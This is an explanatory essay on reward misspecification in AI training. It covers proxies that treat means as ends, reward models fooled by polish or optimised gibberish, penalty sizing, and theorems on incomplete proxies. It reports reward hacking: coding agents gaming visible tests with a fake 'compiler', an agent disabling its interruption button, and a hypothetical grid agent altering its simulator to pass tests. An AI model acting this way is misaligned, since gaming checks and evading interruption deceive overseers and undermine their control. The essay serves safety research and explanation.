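An evaluator with perfect foresight can cause a different problem, in which the learned reward treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

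Their main example has three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state. The trip earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

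Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, one twentieth of M. The round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to go to the instrumental goal and stay there. The same is true for any instrumental reward above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

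People accept the −1 for the sake of what comes next. The proxy counts this loss as a gain, so the agent incurs it at every step.

The paper's main theorem shows how little confusion this takes. Define the value V of a state as the expected total by which future rewards, starting from that state and following the best policy, exceed the long-run average. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

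(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is the true reward. For any fixed β above zero, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. These bounds are cautious. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a β of about 0.021 is already enough.

The instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal, so its value is nearly as high. In the numerical example, the values of the two goals exceed that of the common state by about 97 and 99. Mixing in a fraction β of the value therefore adds roughly βM to the proxy reward for the instrumental goal. The round trip yields only about εM per step, because the agent can rarely reach the terminal goal. Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal is better once βM exceeds εM by more than the penalty of 1.

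Learning from comparisons can produce this mixture. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it, but they also care about where it ends. A person choosing between two cars, for example, may think about how well each will age. Marklund and colleagues assume that evaluators add the value of the final state to the rewards they have seen. If the clips show single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value V plus a constant. With ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

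If anything, more comparisons make the problem worse, because they bring the learned reward closer to the wrong function. The evaluators in this model make no mistakes about the future, so the error comes from how training interprets their choices. Fixing it would require a different formula linking choices to rewards, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any formula could separate means from ends perfectly.

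Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues with learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward gave a positive score for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If a reward model trained on therapists' transcripts gives points for each short success, and treatment ends when the patient recovers, the AI may score highest by repeating the short exercises forever.

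The theorem covers only the three-state example, and its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models. The example suggests looking for problems where the main reward is hard to collect often and a harmful step towards it is easy to repeat. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful, since potential shaping does so without changing how policies rank.

### Shallow features

A reward model may also learn to score something that accompanies good answers in the comparisons but doesn't make them good. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this with the formula

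r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a spurious feature, and α measures how closely the reward tracks q. Let s be polish and α be 0.5. A careful but plain answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.3 scores 0.6. A polished answer with a serious error, q = 0.4 and s = 1, scores 0.7. If polished answers in the comparisons are usually also the better ones, the reward model will predict people's choices well. The problem appears when training starts to produce polish without substance.

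*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers to measure how often this happens. Each pair has a good answer and a flawed one. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented court cases and missing steps in a legal test. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general benchmark.

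The researchers tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some results on particular flaws were much worse. When the flawed answer left out qualifications such as "likely" and "generally", one model with 3 billion parameters chose the good answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%). An agent trained on that model would have an incentive to give legal advice with unwarranted certainty. The same model chose the good answer every time when the flaw was a reversed burden of proof. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, below two of the smaller ones.

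The proposed repair, HARVE, starts with pairs of answers where a reward model preferred the flawed answer to the good one. It finds the direction in which the network's features shift from the good answers to the flawed ones, then removes that direction from the final layer's weights. The repaired model chose the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the kinds of flaw HARVE targeted, but Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired rewards.

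They compared the repair with retraining on 157 of the benchmark's pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons, which gained only about 7 points. This is weak evidence that data can't fix the problem, because there were few pairs and the retraining left the final layer unchanged. In principle, comparisons can correct a learned reward's reliance on a shallow feature if the feature favours the worse answer, but more comparisons in which it favours the better answer would strengthen the mistake.

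A reward model can give a high score even to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that a reward model would rate highly. The main model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They tried two versions of the search on 100 prompts, with eight outputs for each prompt, and compared the scores with those of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

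| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random nonsense | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimised nonsense, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised nonsense, second version | 43.78 | 100% |

The low scores for random nonsense show that the reward model doesn't rate everything unfamiliar highly. The search found the exceptions using only the scores. It ran without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so ordinary training would be much less likely to produce such text. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on public tests and have very large errors elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the nonsense they found to the training data, but they didn't test whether a new search would then find more.

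### Random and systematic mistakes

More comparisons average out random mistakes, but they don't correct for harm that evaluators can't see. Suppose evaluators recognise that clip A is harmful and clip B is not, but press the wrong button 20% of the time. With enough comparisons, the fitted score for B settles about 1.39 (ln(0.8/0.2)) above the score for A. Now suppose the harm in A is hidden and A looks better, so evaluators choose it 80% of the time. The fitted score for A then settles about 1.39 above the score for B, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise.

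*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's errors follow a pattern that can be learned, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way. In one example, an agent reports whether code is correct to an evaluator who can't observe this directly and so can only reward answers that agree with their own best guess. The agent can get more reward by predicting what the evaluator will believe than by reporting the truth, and extra feedback from the same evaluator gives it more chances to learn the pattern of errors.

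Dragan makes a similar distinction about reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. These models could avoid treating forty emojis as better than two, because the comparisons don't show which is better. But if the feedback is systematically biased, they will still infer the wrong preferences from it.

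## When a missing penalty leads to harm and when it does not

A reward model can overlook a harm without producing a harmful agent, as when a stiff gate kept the courier on the road. Getting from a missing penalty to actual damage takes an argument with four premises:

1. The proxy gives no penalty to some harm.
2. In some situation, behaviour that does this harm earns a higher proxy return than any harmless behaviour.
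3. Training finds the harmful behaviour.
4. Nothing else deters the agent, such as habits from earlier training, uncertainty about the reward, or outside limits on what it can do.

The agent will therefore do the harm when that situation arises. This argument is valid if training moves the policy to the best-scoring behaviour it has found, unless something else holds the policy back.

The missing penalty is not enough for this conclusion, because with the stiff gate the first premise is true but the second is false. A missing penalty isn't strictly necessary either, since a penalty of 1 in the original example would leave the garden route with 9 points against 8 for the road, and the robot would still drive through the flowers. A missing penalty matters because it is often why harmful behaviour scores best.

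Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about much larger disasters. Each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, and blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path but not from others. For unpenalised harm, different remedies make different premises false:

| Premise | Kind of remedy | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has no penalty | Collect comparisons that show the harm, or add a penalty by hand | Show evaluators clips of crushed flowers |
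| The harm pays | Make the penalty large enough, or make a harmless option pay more | Build a quicker road |
| Training finds the harm | Limit how far training searches | Stop training before the robot learns the short cut |
| Nothing else deters the agent | Keep it close to a trusted policy, make it cautious, or restrict its actions | Lock the gate |

Some of these remedies work only if the designers have thought of gardens, but others do not require this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward as evidence of what the designer meant, and have the agent plan cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for leaving later tasks achievable, so the agent can lose reward for breaking something useful even if nobody mentioned it.

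### The break-even penalty

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, works out how large a penalty has to be, as a preliminary to training experiments on agents that can earn more by breaking rules. Let Vs be the highest proxy return of any harmful behaviour and Vc the highest proxy return of any harmless behaviour. Now subtract a penalty λ from the return of everything harmful. The best harmful return falls to Vs − λ, while the best harmless return stays at Vc. Harmless behaviour is strictly better exactly when

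Vs − λ < Vc, or equivalently λ > Vs − Vc

The difference Vs − Vc is the break-even penalty. Mixing harmful and harmless behaviour at random can't avoid the effect of this penalty, because the mixture averages returns that are at most Vc, some of them lower.

For the courier, Vs is 10 and Vc is 8, so the break-even penalty is 2. The damage of 20 doesn't appear in the formula because the penalty only has to change which option has the higher value. In the variant where the garden route earns 7, Vs − Vc is −1, so the robot needs no penalty.

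The break-even penalty changes with the situation. If roadworks close the road, the best harmless option is to stay in the depot for a return of 0. The break-even penalty then rises to 10 in the original example and to 7 in the variant, so a penalty of 3 that works on ordinary days would fail. A penalty of 20 would keep the robot out of the garden in all these cases. The robot would still cross the garden if the delivery were worth more than the flowers, such as urgent medicine worth 30.

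A penalty can be too large as well as too small. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a general penalty for disrupting the surroundings, and aims to scale it so that it outweighs the small gain from walking into a vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

The formula also assumes that the harm is certain and that the agent is penalised for it immediately. Suppose the courier can take a narrow lane that earns 10, but slides into a flower bed on one trip in five. If the penalty applies only when the courier hits the flowers, the average penalty is λ/5, so λ has to exceed 10. If the road also leads to an accident on one trip in twenty, choosing the road lowers the risk by only 15 percentage points, and λ has to exceed 2/0.15, or about 13.3.

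Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, extend this reasoning to a whole environment in which every task ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. To find a large enough penalty for unsafe states, they multiply the range of ordinary rewards by the longest expected time to finish, then divide by the smallest difference that changing policy makes to the chance of ending safely. In their simplest example, each step has a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away, so an optimal agent enters the unsafe state unless the reward for doing so is below −2, the figure their formula gives.

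A delayed penalty also has to be larger. Suppose the courier robot receives the penalty only when the flowers die, 20 steps after it crosses the garden, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot chooses a route, the penalty counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full value, so it has to be about 16.5 to outweigh an advantage of 2. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic system some finite penalty is always enough, provided that failure follows within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable. Any larger penalty also works in theory, but designers often can't compute the smallest penalty that is enough.

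*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty can make violations as rare as the designers like, but not impossible, for an agent that keeps some randomness in its choices. If the courier chose each route with probability proportional to e raised to its proxy return, it would still go through the garden on 27% of trips with a penalty of 3. Reducing that to below 1% would require a penalty of about 6.6.

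### Harms that save effort and harms that cost it

Precautions usually take time, so a reward for speed favours leaving them out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. An agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks the direct path. The quickest way through is to push the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 for this. The quick route earns 45 and the careful route 43, so the break-even penalty is 2, the same as the courier's. Two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn high reward without regard to where the box ended up.

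In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave the same puzzle to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which planned routes without further training. Without warnings about danger, Gemini's hidden score was 35 in every run and Sonnet's was between 35 and 38, although the careful route would have scored 43. Once a warning marked each dangerous step, the median score rose to 43 for both models. Both could find the careful route, but the visible reward did not favour it.

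An agent often gains nothing from a harm that takes effort. The courier would lose time if it chased a cat round the block, and the parcel would get no closer to the customer. But an agent may still make the effort if the harm removes an obstacle. In another of the gridworlds, the agent has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it until the episode ends. Its designers do not want it to disable the interruption, but it can do so by walking four extra steps to press a button.

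The direct route earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent and about −100 if it freezes, an average of −29. The route past the button always earns 38. The harmful route therefore earns 4 points less than an uninterrupted direct route because it takes more effort, but 67 more than the direct route's average. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra resources and continued operation can similarly be useful for many objectives, even when neither is the agent's final goal.

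A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, although pressing it would have earned both algorithms the same reward. Rainbow's training data recorded each interruption as if the agent had chosen to move up, so Rainbow did not learn that heading for the goal risked an interruption.

### Ties

When harmful and harmless behaviour earn the same return, the proxy ranks them equally. If the garden route earned 8, any split of trips between the garden and the road would be optimal. Designers can also create a tie by setting a penalty at the break-even point. Massiani and colleagues describe designers who accept a small risk, so that the best policy within their limit takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes this policy optimal, and it makes every other policy optimal too, including the one that always takes the dangerous action.

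When actions earn equal reward, the agent's choice between them depends on the details of training. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) studied language models that earn the same reward for any correct answer. Each update samples K answers and reinforces the correct ones, so common correct answers are reinforced more often than rare ones. If two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, log(p₁/p₂) grows on average in proportion to K(p₁ − p₂), so the more common answer pulls further ahead. An answer with probability far below 1/K rarely appears in the sample, so it has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation where correct answers began with equal probabilities, one took over at random.

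*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) also found that agents facing two equally good moves strongly favoured one of them. So when the reward favours neither harmful nor harmless behaviour, a mostly harmless model will probably become more harmless, and a model whose usual method does damage will probably do more damage.

A KL penalty should prevent this drift. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the form

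π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Two responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. But Lochab and colleagues cite other work in which training amplified the initial imbalance in practice, even with a KL penalty.

Exact ties are unusual with a neural reward model. It will give slightly different scores to two answers that people consider equally good. The warning by Amodei and colleagues about doing damage for a tiny advantage applies here too, because the advantage can be a difference in scores that nobody intended.

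### Harms that pay only in rare situations

The courier with the stiff gate behaves well until roadworks close the road. If that happens on one trip in 10,000, a thousand test trips have about a 10% chance of including any roadworks, while a fleet that makes a million deliveries will meet them about 100 times. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has the same limit because it tests models on samples of past conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

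*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the general condition. Suppose a harmful kind of behaviour occurs with probability ε on each run, developers run m tests, and users later run the system N times. The behaviour will probably appear only after release if mε is far below 1 and Nε is about 1 or more.

Developers can try to extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output and uses the pattern to predict what will happen over far more queries. This assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. If no test trip included roadworks, a forecast for the courier would be based only on days when the road was open.

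### Why a reward can omit most harms

Whether the courier's best policy is harmful depends more on which route its reward model scores highest than on how many penalties are missing. The model might fail to penalise a thousand kinds of damage, from ramming parked cars to digging up lawns, and the best policy would still be harmless if one harmless route outscored every harmful one. But a single harmful route is enough to make the best policy harmful if it scores highest.

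Something similar may explain a result with language models. A reward for solving mathematics problems or writing working code does not penalise hate speech or dangerous advice. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful requests to compare models before and after training on such rewards. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, but it rose by about 25 points in two models that learned mathematics by imitating example solutions.

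Cho and colleagues explain this with the same exponential formula. If harmful ways of answering succeed as often as harmless ones, training multiplies both by the same factor on average, so the share of harmful answers stays the same. Suppose instead that the harmful ways always succeed and the harmless ones succeed half the time. If 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful before training, then training with β = 0.1 raises that share to 94%.

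The experiments mostly cover the favourable case, since giving dangerous advice doesn't help a model solve equations. The average also hides some deterioration. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers on the largest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

### Why a list of harms cannot settle the question

Checking that a reward penalises every harm would require a complete list of harms, which Amodei and colleagues doubted anyone could write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to writing a contract. Economists accept that nobody can routinely write a complete contract, so they study how to write the best incomplete one, and the paper recommends the same approach to rewards. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every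 possible pair of prompt and response.

Even a complete list of missing penalties would not show designers which of them lead to harm, because that depends on whether the highest-scoring harmful option beats the highest-scoring harmless one in each situation. Suppose the courier's designers add a large penalty for garden damage, and a path through a school playground earns 9. The missing playground penalty made no difference while the garden route earned 10, but now the playground is the highest-scoring route. The designers would have to keep adding penalties until the highest-scoring option was harmless.

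It is much easier to prove that some harmful behaviour earns more reward than to prove that none does. Shen built tasks with known rules, calculated an upper limit on what an agent could earn while following them, and then recorded a rule-breaking run that earned more, which is enough to prove that breaking the rules can increase reward. To prove that a reward function is safe, designers would need an upper limit on what any harmful behaviour could earn, including behaviour nobody has thought of.

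## Why stronger optimisation makes omissions more costly

A reward function that ignores gardens does no damage while the courier robot can't open gates. If the robot later learns to open them, the garden route may become its best option, even though the reward function hasn't changed. A stronger optimiser has more options, and so more chances to find one that scores well because of something the proxy leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete proxy is bound to leave people worse off than they were at the start.

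### Attributes that compete for resources

In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes, one for each thing people care about. Utility U, which corresponds to the true reward, rises with each attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The designers give a robot a proxy that rises with J < L of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

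By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the budget this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy value, so the robot would not yet have stopped.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none of them can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little of the other two. This state is worth 16, and the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), is worth 20. The designers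 put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the system raises those two equally and takes equally from the others, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, an extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of a unit, but by the fourth row it reduces diversity by seven units. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86, so almost all of the final loss comes from the last 1% of the improvement in the proxy. Designers who watched only the first three stages would have seen the proxy and true utility rise together.

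Theorem 1 doesn't imply that people end up worse off than they started. If the proxy also included diversity, the system would finish at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). This outcome is worth 17.3, less than the best possible value but more than the starting value of 16, even though well-being has fallen to its minimum.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which every omission eventually does unlimited damage. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u must be compact, which in this model means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within the set. This condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every continuous proxy that rises with fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that full optimisation of the proxy reduces true utility to u or lower whenever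 the lowest possible value of attribute k is below B.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the possible states worth at least u has the highest proxy value. If attribute k can fall further in that state, the robot can lower it to raise the proxy further. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least u, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy must end up in a state worth less than u.

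A smaller example shows what the conditions do. Let two attributes a and b add up to at most 10, and let utility be

U = −2^(−a) − 2^(−b)

An extra unit of either attribute adds less value the more of it there is. The even split (5, 5) is worth about −0.06. If the proxy includes only a, the robot lowers b as far as it can to raise a. When b can't fall below 0, the robot ends at (10, 0), worth about −1. When b can fall to −5, it ends at (15, −5), worth −32. When b can fall to −10, it ends at (20, −10), worth −1,024.

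Suppose instead that utility is a + b. The robot can still run b down to its minimum, but each unit of b it gives up yields one unit of a, so the total stays at 10. The theorem doesn't apply, because states such as (1,000, −990) are possible and have a utility of 10, so the set is not compact. Losses can be unlimited only if the trade-offs get steadily worse, either because each extra unit of a good thing adds less utility or because producing it uses up more of something else.

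They also need competition for resources. Because the constraint rises with every attribute, reducing any omitted attribute always makes room for more of what the proxy rewards. This corresponds to the premise in the four-premise argument that causing the harm increases the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a recommender system, where posts compete for the same attention, but less so for the courier with the stiff gate, which gains nothing by crushing flowers. It may become more realistic as agents grow more capable, since a capable agent can find uses for land, energy or attention that a weaker one can't.

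### Updating the proxy

Designers can avoid the loss by changing the proxy while the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose including whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the budget it uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value x has sensitivity 1/(2x). This is initially 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy was the right one at the start.

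A wasteful enough robot could ruin this plan by destroying much of the diversity for a small gain in revenue. Against the worst possible robot, the designers can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes the other attributes no more than its gains on the proxy require. They also assume that utility has diminishing returns and that the constraint tightens at an increasing rate. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. If the designers update the proxy often enough, relative to how fast the robot changes the world, true utility improves steadily until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

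In the example, the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) if it draws equally on diversity and well-being, and the designers can stop it there. If it draws only on diversity, the guarantee stops holding at about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7), which is worth 19.4. If the system can also leave every omitted attribute unchanged, the designers can always reach the optimum by repeatedly giving it a proxy made up of the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. Trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading well-being for engagement gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

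All of this depends on the designers knowing what the omitted attributes are currently worth, and on the robot letting them change its proxy. The designers might know the current value of diversity, which they are aware of though they find it hard to measure, but they can't know it for a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Proxies that include everything

According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth (2026) criticised the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* for considering only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could instead include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if raising any attribute would mean lowering another. Cross and colleagues proved that when attribute values are bounded, optimising some proxy with wrong trade-off rates drives true utility to a level η or below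 if and only if some efficient state has true utility of η or less.

In the recommendation example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is efficient but worth only 10. A proxy that gives revenue a weight of 1 and each of the other attributes a weight of 0.01 leads to a state worth about 10.3, less than the 14.1 that results from omitting diversity and well-being.

Cross and colleagues also considered what testing can guarantee. Suppose the designers can ensure that the proxy differs from the true value by more than some tolerance in only a tiny fraction of states. In a continuous, bounded world, however small the tolerance and the fraction, some proxy that meets this standard will still be highest in the state people like least. Such a proxy can match the true value almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state, which a strong enough optimiser would find. Cross and colleagues stress that they have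 shown only that such proxies exist, and that the one in their proof is not very natural. It is still unknown how often training produces anything similar.

### Experiments with stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported the first systematic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

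In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a slip road, and an agent controls some of the cars. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway no longer had to brake and far outnumbered the waiting ones. Average journey time also rose because the waiting cars were stuck. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, above which the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped.

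When an agent always takes the option with the highest score, a small change in the reward can change its behaviour abruptly. If the courier's garden route earns a proxy reward of 7.99, the best policy under the proxy takes the road, for a true return of 8. If the garden route earns 8.01, that policy goes through the flowers, for a true return of about −12. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) explains this by again treating policies as points, plotted by how often they visit each state. The possible policies form a region, and full optimisation selects the corner farthest in the direction set by the reward. If the region is nearly flat, a slight change in that direction can move the choice from the best corner to the worst.

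Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. Only one of the four proxies that gave some consideration too little weight led to a fall, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing, ignored a cost or monitored only part of the system. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a missing term may be more dangerous than an underweighted one.

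Larger networks weren't always worse. In Riverraid, the designers wanted a high game score, while the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and not shooting. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more by passing more checkpoints. The proxy and true rewards were usually strongly and positively correlated, so poor correlation doesn't explain most of the failures. Pan and colleagues also tested three simple methods for detecting bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

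The relationship with size is less clear in language models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a visible set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, perhaps because they better understood what the tests were for. The gap also reflects incompetence, since a weak model may build features that don't work together even when it isn't gaming the tests.

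By contrast, more search, in the form of extra rounds of revision against the visible tests, didn't reliably close the gap and widened it in several set-ups. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorised test inputs. A more capable model may therefore better understand the designers' intentions, but more search against the same proxy gives it more chances to find an exploit.

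Other results are similarly mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in model size for reward hacking in one training environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models. It does not infer a general effect of size from differences between models, because they also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

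### Rewards that judge only outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who gave the example of Alice's vegetables, make a more general argument about highly capable agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study rewards that depend only on the outcome, which they call consequentialist. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, whereas training a system to imitate doctors judges its actions directly. Consequentialist rewards are attractive because they let a system discover methods that nobody knows, but this also means that designers can't inspect those methods in advance.

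In their model, the designers choose a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what the designers want. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. That is useless but mostly harmless.
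- The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot might, for instance, rearrange the world to maximise a random function of its camera images.

They assume V̄ is at least zero and focus on cases where it is close to zero and far below V₀. They then choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. They call an agent catastrophic if its expected true reward is below V†. Depending on the threshold, "catastrophic" can mean anything from destroying most of what people value to doing slightly worse than a useless robot.

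One practical example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on how many power cuts occur and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit and safety equipment shuts down part of the grid. The agent relaxes the limits to reduce the number of cuts and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the risk of a huge blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer because it would struggle to get any software change accepted.

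### How much information a safe proxy needs

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower limit on how much a safe proxy has to reveal about the true reward. They measure this by the mutual information I, in bits. If the designers describe what they want in a message of k bits, then the proxy can't contain more than k bits of information about the true reward. An agent avoids catastrophe only if

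I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

Suppose the threshold V† is 0.5, the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then

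D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits of information about the true reward.

A simplified case shows why the multiplication occurs. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. If scores were random, that outcome would have a 1% chance of being safe. To raise the chance to 50%, the designers need scores that give a safe outcome the highest score in about half of the groups, which takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designers have to supply at least 2.33 million bits in total.

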